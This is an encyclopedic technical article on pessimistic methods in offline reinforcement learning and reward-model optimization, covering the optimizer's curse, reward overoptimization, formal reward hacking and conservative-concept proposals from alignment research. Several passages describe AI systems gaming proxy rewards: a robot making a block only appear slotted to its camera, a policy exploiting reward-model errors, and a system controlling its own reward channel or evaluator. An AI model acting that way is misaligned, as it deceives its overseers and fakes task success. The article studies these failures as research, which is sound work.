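# Pessimism under uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning and reward-model optimization

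## How optimizing a learned value or reward exploits its errors

Pessimism under uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing among options by a learned score. A pessimistic system estimates how good each option is, then lowers the estimate where it has little evidence, so it chooses a poorly known option over a familiar one only if the poorly known option looks much better. Researchers use these methods mainly in offline reinforcement learning and reward-model optimization. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a behavior from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logged robot trials, with no further interaction with the environment. Reward-model optimization means tuning a system, usually a language model, to score highly on a network that predicts human judgments of quality. In both fields, an optimizer searches for high scores, and because the scores contain errors,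 it tends to select options whose scores are too high.

### Values learned from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the world moves to a next state s′. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a medical example in which the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less in this total.

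The standard way to learn Q-values is the Bellman update. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), it moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The reward r comes from the data. The other term is the system's own current estimate of what the best next action is worth, and nothing requires that action to appear in the data.

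An offline dataset records the decisions of an earlier policy, called the behavior policy. The dataset's support is the set of situations and actions it contains, and its coverage is how well it represents what a different policy would do. For example, a million records of mild treatments give poor coverage for a policy that prescribes aggressive ones. Steier calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning because, where it fails completely, no amount of data guarantees an improved policy without further assumptions.

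### Scores learned from comparisons

With a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability

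1 / (1 + exp(−(score of y − score of y′))).

A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88 percent chance. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. The resulting score is the proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is the true reward.

The base policy is the model before optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to that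 under the base policy, then average over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Picking the option with the highest estimate favors overestimates, even when every estimate is unbiased. If 100 options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 2.5. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* includes a table that gives 5.015 as the average gap between the largest and smallest of 100 such draws, and by symmetry the largest averages half of that. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. For a large number of options n, it grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n, so searching over more options makes the overestimate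 worse, but slowly.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values spread apart, and in practice, options do differ in value.

Uneven evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose sixty options are all truly worth 0. The estimates for fifty of them have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other ten have less data and a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate averages 1.12 among the fifty and 3.08 among the ten, and one of the ten has the highest estimate overall about 96% of the time. Maximization therefore tends to select options with sparse data, even though the noise in each estimate is as likely to be negative as positive.

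The classical remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward what is typical for the group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the term, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both used this method. In the simplest normal case, the analyst multiplies an estimate's distance from the group average by Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(noise)). If true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 2.5 shrinks to 1.25 when the noise has standard deviation 1, and to 0.5 when it has standard deviation 2. When the assumed spreads are right, this removes the disappointment on average. Pessimism goes further and scores an option below its best estimate.

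### Bellman updates feed the error back in

The selection effect occurs once in a one-off choice but at every update in Q-learning, because each target contains a maximum over estimates and the next estimates are fitted to those targets. In a task where every reward is 0, each state offers ten actions, and every round of fitting adds fresh independent noise of standard deviation 1, the first update with γ = 0.99 sets targets that are too high by 1.52 on average. The next update takes a maximum over these inflated values, which raises the average error to about 3.0. With further updates, the error levels off near 152, although every true value is 0. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, but they accumulate in the same way.

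In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to state-action pairs missing from its data. They attributed it to a lack of data near the pair, a finite sample that misrepresents how the environment responds, and a training loss that weights situations by how common they are in the dataset, regardless of what the new policy would do.

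The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network to maximize a learned Q-function. An offline agent was trained on three kinds of data: all the experience a very exploratory agent gathered over a million steps, the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that supplied the data. The simultaneous case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm on the same data, and the gap still appeared in every trial. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

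An agent that can act in its environment will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, so overestimates even help by encouraging exploration. An offline agent has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot test the action and never gets this correction.

More data of the same kind does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting errors in its learned values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reproduces results for a simulated running robot in which the policy's actual return first rose with training and then fell sharply. Enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting. The paper attributes the problem to the actions on which the Q-function is evaluated. During training, every next state s′ comes from the dataset, but the next action a′ can be unfamiliar because the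 policy chooses it for its high Q-value.

Fujimoto and colleagues responded with BCQ, an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the data and gives more weight to the lower of two Q-estimates. It matched or beat the behavior policy in all their tasks. But in a follow-up study, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which used data from a single behavior policy, even the existing methods designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

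### Proxy reward parts from true reward

A reward model has no Bellman update, so its errors do not compound in this way, but optimizing against it changes the outputs it has to score. Its training comparisons typically come from the base policy or something close to it. Best-of-n with a large n picks responses with extremely high scores, which are rare in the training set, and reinforcement learning can go further by making responses common that the base policy almost never wrote. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model scores length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

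Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences of optimizing a learned reward. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

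Proxy reward kept climbing. Gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. They chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so a later, higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance.

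One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score described a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 recovered to a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curve appears only when they are averaged.

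The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward still rises with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's failure outside its training distribution, where the proxy tracks the gold reward less closely. A remedy must therefore address systematic errors on unfamiliar inputs as well as random noise.

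Gao et al. (2022) found that adding a KL penalty did not increase gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. A larger limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people want.

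In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and its error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, where true rewards are independent normal draws, the attainable gain over the base policy from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows as the square root of min(log M, K). Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. They tested how the gain depends on M,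 using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under the law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 11 percent.

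### Reward hacking, defined

This is commonly called reward hacking, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no plan with a higher proxy score cleans fewer rooms.

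Safe cases like that one depend on a limited set of policies. When the set includes all stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if any change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, however unlikely an optimizer is to find it. Still, an imperfect proxy cannot be safe under unlimited optimization, so protection has to come from restricting the search or changing the score.

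### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimistic methods change the score. Most of them are versions of one formula:

score = mean − λ × uncertainty

The mean is the best estimate of an option's value, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The uncertainty should be epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it. Designers may derive it from a statistical margin or disagreement among several models trained for the same task.

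The sixty worthless options show what the formula can do. With λ = 2 and correct uncertainties, the ten poorly measured options win about 18 percent of the time, down from 96. But the system has to estimate the uncertainty as well, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose it rates three of the ten as precisely as the well-measured fifty:

| Options, all truly worth 0 | Actual noise | Estimated uncertainty | Average best estimate | Same, after the penalty |
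|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 well measured | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 7 poorly measured | 2 | 2 | 2.70 | −1.30 |
| 3 poorly measured, rated as precise | 2 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.69 |

Those three now win about 60 percent of the time, up from about 29 percent without a penalty. The penalty has eliminated most of the competition from options whose uncertainty is large and correctly estimated, so selection now more often picks options whose uncertainty is underestimated. Whether a penalty used in practice stops the exploitation of errors or redirects it toward such options depends on whether the estimated uncertainty is high wherever the mean is badly wrong.

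## What a conservative system is supposed to guarantee

Pessimistic scoring should produce conservatism, meaning behavior that stays close to what the examples show to be acceptable. The penalty for uncertainty does not guarantee this on its own, because an unfamiliar option can still score highest despite it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have described conservatism separately from any scoring rule.

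### A narrow boundary around burritos

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In his example, a system trains on five burritos and, as negative examples, five other objects, and then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. An ordinary classifier learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups. That rule need not exclude a burrito laced with botulinum toxin unless a negative example contained some. Even if the designers add a botulinum example, the rule may admit burritos containing ricin or radioactive iodine, so they would have to think of every poison in advance.

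A conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as few things as possible. Suppose a system learns the rule from five good burritos, none of which contains poison. A narrow rule fitted to them may exclude poisons that nobody listed. The rule must also be simple, because otherwise it could admit only those five exact burritos, and the system would be unable to make a sixth.

Yudkowsky also gives a version with numbers. A user says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit:

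| Rule | New numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

The first rule is the simplest, and the last is the narrowest but, in Yudkowsky's view, not simple. The middle two are conservative.

A simple classifier with a large penalty on false positives is not necessarily conservative. Commenters on Arbital suggested that the two were equivalent, with a penalty perhaps a hundred times the one on false negatives. But in the number example, all four rules classify all seven numbers correctly, so each has an error penalty of zero whatever the weights, and the preference for simplicity selects "all odd numbers". The penalty applies only to mistakes on labeled examples, while conservatism is meant for data that is ambiguous in ways the designers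 have not noticed.

### Neither the simplest concept nor the smallest

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats conservative concepts as an open research problem. In its example, a system is given scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its designers want it to make a fairly average screwdriver. If the system uses the simplest concept that fits these examples, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. The smallest concept covers only the 10,000 originals, so the system could not make any screwdrivers, because it cannot copy an original to the precision of the scans.

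They doubt that standard methods solve this. A system that builds whatever its classifier accepts most confidently will build things the classifier wrongly accepts, because strange edge cases are rare among the negative examples. Labeling some of these cases helps only partly, because people find them hard to judge and the retrained classifier still makes other mistakes. Another method trains a generator until a second network cannot tell its products from real examples. But the second network may detect differences that the generator cannot remove, such as a slightly wrong shade of paint.

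Under one definition they consider, a conservative concept contains only the unambiguously positive cases. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning makes this precise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible given the data, classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. If the hypotheses are the first three rules in the table, the learner accepts 7, rejects 8, and asks about 9 and 21. If the fourth rule is added, the learner never accepts a new number without asking.

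The guarantee holds only if the learner's set of hypotheses includes a correct one. If the user's real rule is "odd numbers except 7", the three hypotheses all wrongly include 7, so the learner accepts it without asking. In 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues also doubted whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, with more in common than matching human intuition.

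### Causes and appearances

A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so even a very narrow boundary around images can include both. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary to enclose what the system models as the causes of the observations.

A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a real case they heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Researchers trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, then trained it to bring about situations it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. As the commenter remembered it, adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed the problem.

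Taylor and colleagues expect that adding sensors will not work for highly capable systems. In their example, a system must put food in a room, and its evidence comes from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a deceived person produce the same readings as a sandwich.

They sketch an alternative in which the system learns a compact description φ(S) of each state S of the world. It takes a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, and scores other states by their closeness to it:

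U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

If φ must also help predict what the system would observe after further actions, it has to distinguish the sandwich from the picture, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. The sketch fails if the system feeds its own sensors a simulation that matches every later observation. Requiring φ to change slowly might help, since the moment before the simulation starts still looks different from a room with a sandwich, but nobody had worked this out formally.

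The same issue arises when language models grade their own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, derive conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats doing the task. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, considers a model that behaves as intended on a trusted dataset and then earns a high reward on a new input. One possible test of whether it earned the reward for the same reasons as before is to compare the model's internal activations in the two cases.

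### Conservative plans

A system could also make an ordinary burrito by a dangerous method. Conservative planning means preferring plans that resemble approved plans or the usual ways of getting such results. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble the burrito. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a game character has to move a box across a room and can fly. If the human players in the demonstrations only ran, a conservative plan keeps the character on the ground.

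Sometimes the unusual plan is better in other respects, such as having fewer side effects. The system could then flag the unusual step for the user to check.

Yudkowsky warns that strong optimization may find loopholes here too. Even a narrow concept can include a few dangerous instances, and an optimizer looking for the cheapest burrito within the boundary may choose one. As in the sixty-option example, the search favors options that the safeguard gets wrong. One suggested repair is to reject anything that is the only conservative instance with the special property the optimizer wants. But any planned event is special in that the system planned it, so this repair could reject everything.

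### Does conservatism need separate work?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought much of this effort might be unnecessary. Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In one, designers hope the system will generalize "burrito" to new cases as they intend. In the other, designers define a burrito as whatever some evaluation process would accept given enough time, and they can run that process.

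Christiano felt hopeless about relying on intended generalization. If a process can be run, a learner that acquires the concept "definitely a burrito" can make definite burritos and earn high reward. So if the concept is easy to learn, ordinary training should produce good behavior, and research on conservative concepts would only explain what the learner does.

Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much easier than building an evaluator that could detect every poison. He also asked what would stop the system from seizing control of the evaluator's output or using a poison its builders didn't know about.

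Christiano thought the main question was how powerful the evaluator has to be. If it only needs to be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, it is practical to run. An evaluator that checks 1 percent of cases, using 50 times the maker's resources each time, increases total resource use by only half. It could also check the steps of a plan before the system takes them, and inspect the maker's computation. Christiano did not think that just asking for a verdict would be enough, and said the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy that lets the evaluator win.

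The objection is strongest when designers can keep running the evaluation. In offline reinforcement learning, they cannot. Hospital records, for example, do not show what an untried treatment would have done. The problem is similar with a fixed reward model, because annotators could judge the new responses but the optimizer uses only the model's scores. Conservatism needs separate work when evaluation is unavailable, too expensive or too late to prevent harm. These are also the main situations in which pessimistic methods are useful.

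### Extending concepts correctly

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argues that an aligned system must do more than stay close to examples, because training data is always insufficient. It also needs to be capable of concept extrapolation, which *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines as taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one.

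In an example from the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, every training image of a smiling person has "happy" written on it, and every image of an unsmiling person has "sad". When the system is later given images in which the word doesn't match the face, it should detect this and produce several candidate rewards, including one based on the expression and one based on the text.

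Armstrong objects to rules that only keep a system near a baseline. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* describes an agent that must take a vase off a conveyor belt before it smashes. A baseline rule would let the agent reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt afterward. Armstrong would instead have the agent learn what typically happens in similar environments, where people rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. He expects the agent to be far too conservative at first and plans to loosen its restrictions later.

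Conservatism still has a role when the candidate meanings conflict. In the interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards. With two candidates, an option worth 5 under each then beats one worth 9.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, although both options' rewards sum to 10. He calls this a placeholder, and it does not work for candidates that are direct opposites.

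*Reward splintering for AI design* adds the option of asking people which candidate reward they meant. This begins to fail once the system can predict that different questions would lead to different rewards, because it could then choose its reward by choosing the question. Extrapolation may produce more useful systems than closeness does, but it relies on the kind of generalization that Christiano considered hopeless.

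### Five requirements

There is no agreed definition of conservatism in this literature. The following list is a working summary of what a conservative system should deliver, in a form that designers can check:

1. No overestimation outside the data. Where the data is sparse, the system's scores should rarely exceed the true values.
2. Behavior that the examples support. The system should choose actions and produce results like those that the examples show to be acceptable.
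3. Familiarity in causes as well as appearance. A good result should come about in the way that good results did in the examples, and should not just look the same to a camera or a grader.
4. No catastrophic novel act. When no option is clearly acceptable, the system should use a safe fallback, such as asking.
5. Continued usefulness. The system should still do the task well enough to be worth running.

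The penalty in a pessimistic score directly addresses the first requirement. Meeting that requirement does not ensure the second, because a system with accurate scores may still choose an unprecedented action that scores well. The robot with the block shows that behavior can look right and still fail the third, so each requirement needs its own test.

For the fourth, Steven Byrnes, in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, proposes that the system predict a reward for each part of a plan and score the plan by the lowest prediction. If the predictions are 9, 8 and −5, the plan scores −5 even though the average is 4, so doing nothing, which scores 0, is better. Byrnes acknowledges that the threshold is hard to set, since a system that is too cautious can't do anything. Doing nothing can also be the wrong fallback, for example in the middle of an operation.

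The fifth requirement is needed because a system that always refuses to act can satisfy the first four. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can defer to a human mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, the agent will probably not cause a given unprecedented event unless the mentor has caused it first. In a post about the work, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism needed for confidence in its safety.

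## Lower confidence bounds: subtracting a margin for uncertainty

A designer can subtract a margin from each estimate to keep scores from exceeding true values where data is sparse. The result is a lower confidence bound if the margin is large enough that the true value is very probably no lower than the result. Under the lower-confidence-bound rule, a system takes the option with the highest bound. The rule is a case of the general formula mean − λ × uncertainty, and there is a short proof of how much it can lose.

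### The guarantee for a single choice

Suppose a system must choose one action. Write r(a) for the true expected reward of action a, r̂(a) for the estimate, and Γ(a) for the margin. The margins are valid if, for every action at once,

|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ Γ(a).

Let â be the action with the highest r̂(a) − Γ(a), and let a* be any action to compare it with, such as the truly best one. If the margins are valid, then

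r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first inequality holds because the estimate for â is at most Γ(â) too high. The second holds because the rule picks the action with the highest lower bound, which is â. The third holds because the estimate for a* is at most Γ(a*) too low, and the rule subtracts Γ(a*) once more. The value of the chosen action is therefore at most 2Γ(a*) below that of a*. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the same argument in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call it folklore.

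The final bound does not include the margin of the chosen action. For plain maximization of r̂, the same steps bound the loss by Γ(a*) + Γ(â), and Γ(â) can be very large because maximization tends to select actions with little data. Under the lower-confidence-bound rule, having almost no data on a thousand bad actions does no harm if their margins are valid.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, supplies such margins. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are k actions, and the log holds n independent records of action a, the margin

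Γ(a) = √(log(2k/δ) / 2n)

is valid for all logged actions together with probability at least 1 − δ. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use this margin and assign an action with no records an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1. Four times as much data halves the margin. The number of actions matters much less: for δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.59/√n with four actions and 2.96/√n with a million.

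### Four actions

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a log contains actions A, B and C but not D. A model predicts a reward of 0.99 for D. Since no reward can fall outside the range, a margin of 1 is valid for D whatever the model predicts.

| Action | Records | Estimate | Bound with margin 1/√n | Bound with margin 1.593/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| B | 100 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.541 |
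| C | 4 | 0.95 | 0.450 | 0.154 |
| D | 0 | 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

Plain maximization picks D, the only action with no evidence. With a margin of 1/√n, the lower-confidence-bound rule picks B. If the margins are valid, B is worth at least 0.600 and is at most 0.063 worse than A. The loss bound 2Γ is uninformative for C and D because it equals 1 for C and 2 for D, and no loss can exceed 1. If C is worth 0.95 and B 0.70, choosing B loses 0.25.

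The 1/√n margin makes the arithmetic easy, but it is too small to give much confidence. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a 73 percent chance that this margin covers the error for any one action. The last column uses the Hoeffding margin for four actions and 95 percent confidence. With that margin, the rule picks A by 0.009.

Even in a problem this small, the choice of action depends on the strength of the penalty. With a margin of c/√n for the logged actions, the rule picks C when c is below 0.625, B when c is between 0.625 and about 1.46, and A when c is larger. At c = 0 it picks the logged action with the highest average, and at very large c it picks the one with the most records.

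### From one choice to many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to tasks with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step, after which the remaining value is 0. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state s and action a, it uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, taking the next state's value from the previous round.
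2. It subtracts a margin Γₕ(s, a).
3. It clips the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
4. In each state it selects the action with the highest result, and records that result as the state's value.

The margins are valid if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, Γₕ(s, a) is at least as large as the error in the first operation for every state, action and step. In that case, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy π* by at most

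2 · Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the sum runs over all H steps, and the expectation is over the states and actions that π* would meet in the real environment.

The proof repeats the one-step argument. With valid margins, no score exceeds the true expected reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Applying this backward from the last step shows that the estimated value of the starting state is no higher than the learned policy's true value there. Each score is also at most 2Γₕ too low, and the algorithm's choice scores at least as high as the action π* prefers. Adding up these shortfalls along the path of π* gives the bound. In ordinary Q-learning, each maximum passes overestimates back to earlier steps. Here the values passed back are too low, so an action that leads to poorly covered states gets a low score even if the log covers the action itself well.

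Jin and colleagues also explain why the first kind of error is so harmful by splitting the shortfall of any learned policy into three parts: optimization error, intrinsic uncertainty and what they call spurious correlation. Optimization error disappears if the policy always takes the action with the highest score. Intrinsic uncertainty is the estimation error along the path of π*, and that path does not depend on the dataset. Spurious correlation is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse. A valid margin removes it, leaving only intrinsic uncertainty.

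For a concrete margin, they assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features, φ(s, a). The margin is then

Γₕ(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

where Λₕ adds up φφᵀ over the records for step h, plus the identity matrix. It is small when the data contains many records with similar features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, it reduces to β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records of that pair. The multiplier β grows in proportion to d and H, apart from logarithms. The authors prove that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a factor of about β.

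The bounds can still be too loose to use. For small, countable problems, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyzes a version with a margin of order H/√n.

For a ten-step task with 100 records for each state-action pair on the optimal path, the margin from *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* is 1 per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. The resulting bound is 20, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 1 takes 40,000 records per pair.

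### Only the comparison policy needs coverage

Both bounds depend on the margins of the policy used for comparison and on no others. Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a condition on the dataset. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted by γ, that it spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with that pair. The coverage coefficient of π is the smallest number C for which

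d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every s and a.

A coefficient of 1 means that the data matches what π would do, as when π is the expert whose decisions were logged. In the four-action example, an action's coefficient is the total number of records divided by the number for that action, which gives about 1.1 for A, 11 for B, 276 for C and infinity for D.

Much of the earlier theory required a finite coefficient for every policy, a condition that D alone would violate. With lower confidence bounds, the expected loss against an action with coefficient C is at most of order √(C · log(2Nk)/N), where N is the total number of records. This bound holds for any covered action, optimal or not, so the system can compete with the best behavior that the data covers well.

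Plain maximization has no such guarantee, even with excellent data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem in which the best action has a coefficient of at most 1.1 and plain maximization still loses almost 0.3 on average.

For tasks with many steps and S states, their bound is of order √(S · C / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the coefficient of the optimal policy. They show that this bound requires 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as their lower bound, and they expected a sharper margin to remove this gap. According to Steier, later work settled the best possible rate for model-based methods in problems with small, countable sets of states and actions.

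Lower confidence bounds are not always the best way to use such data. If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error from copying the most frequent action shrinks exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the margin lets their rule match this rate and also remain near-optimal when the best action is rarer. With two or more states, copying loses this advantage because the most frequent action can be wrong in some states however much data there is. In that setting, the lower-confidence-bound rule achieves nearly the best possible rate at every level of coverage, without needing that level as an input.

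### Overestimates do more harm than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a bound that covers any learned score, pessimistic or not. Let f be the true objective, f̂ the score that the system maximizes, and x* the truly best option. The loss is at most

min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

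The minimum is small if at least one good option has a score that is not far below its true value, so underestimating the other good options is harmless. But a single option with a score far above its true value makes the maximum large and can ruin the result.

They then subtract α times the uncertainty, with α between 0 and 1. The resulting bound multiplies the uncertainty of one good policy by 1 + α and the largest uncertainty of any policy by 1 − α, so the second term vanishes at α = 1. They argue that the worst case for plain maximization is also typical of real tasks, where bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data leaves the values of most policies uncertain.

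Buckman and colleagues also analyze methods that penalize distance from the policy that collected the data. They show that such a penalty amounts to an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible uncertainty wherever the new policy deviates. The penalty therefore does not shrink as data accumulates, and the method may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Results in a small gridworld, with up to 200,000 recorded steps, matched this prediction, and the method that used real uncertainty estimates did best.

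They also ran neural-network tests on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps per dataset. The pessimistic method copied near-optimal players well and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones. In Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, while plain maximization was near-optimal on moderately exploratory data. The penalty there prevented the system from using information in the data.

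### Does the theory single out pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues tested the case for pessimism in the one-step setting. They considered all rules that maximize r̂(a) + α/√n. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives plain maximization, and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound. Systems that can experiment usually use an upper confidence bound because it directs them toward actions they have rarely tried.

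Rules are often compared by minimax regret, the largest expected loss a rule can incur over all problems with given numbers of records. By this measure, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, provided α is not too large in either direction. This is because the worst case involves the action with the fewest records, and if that action might be either the best or the worst, no rule can do well on every problem.

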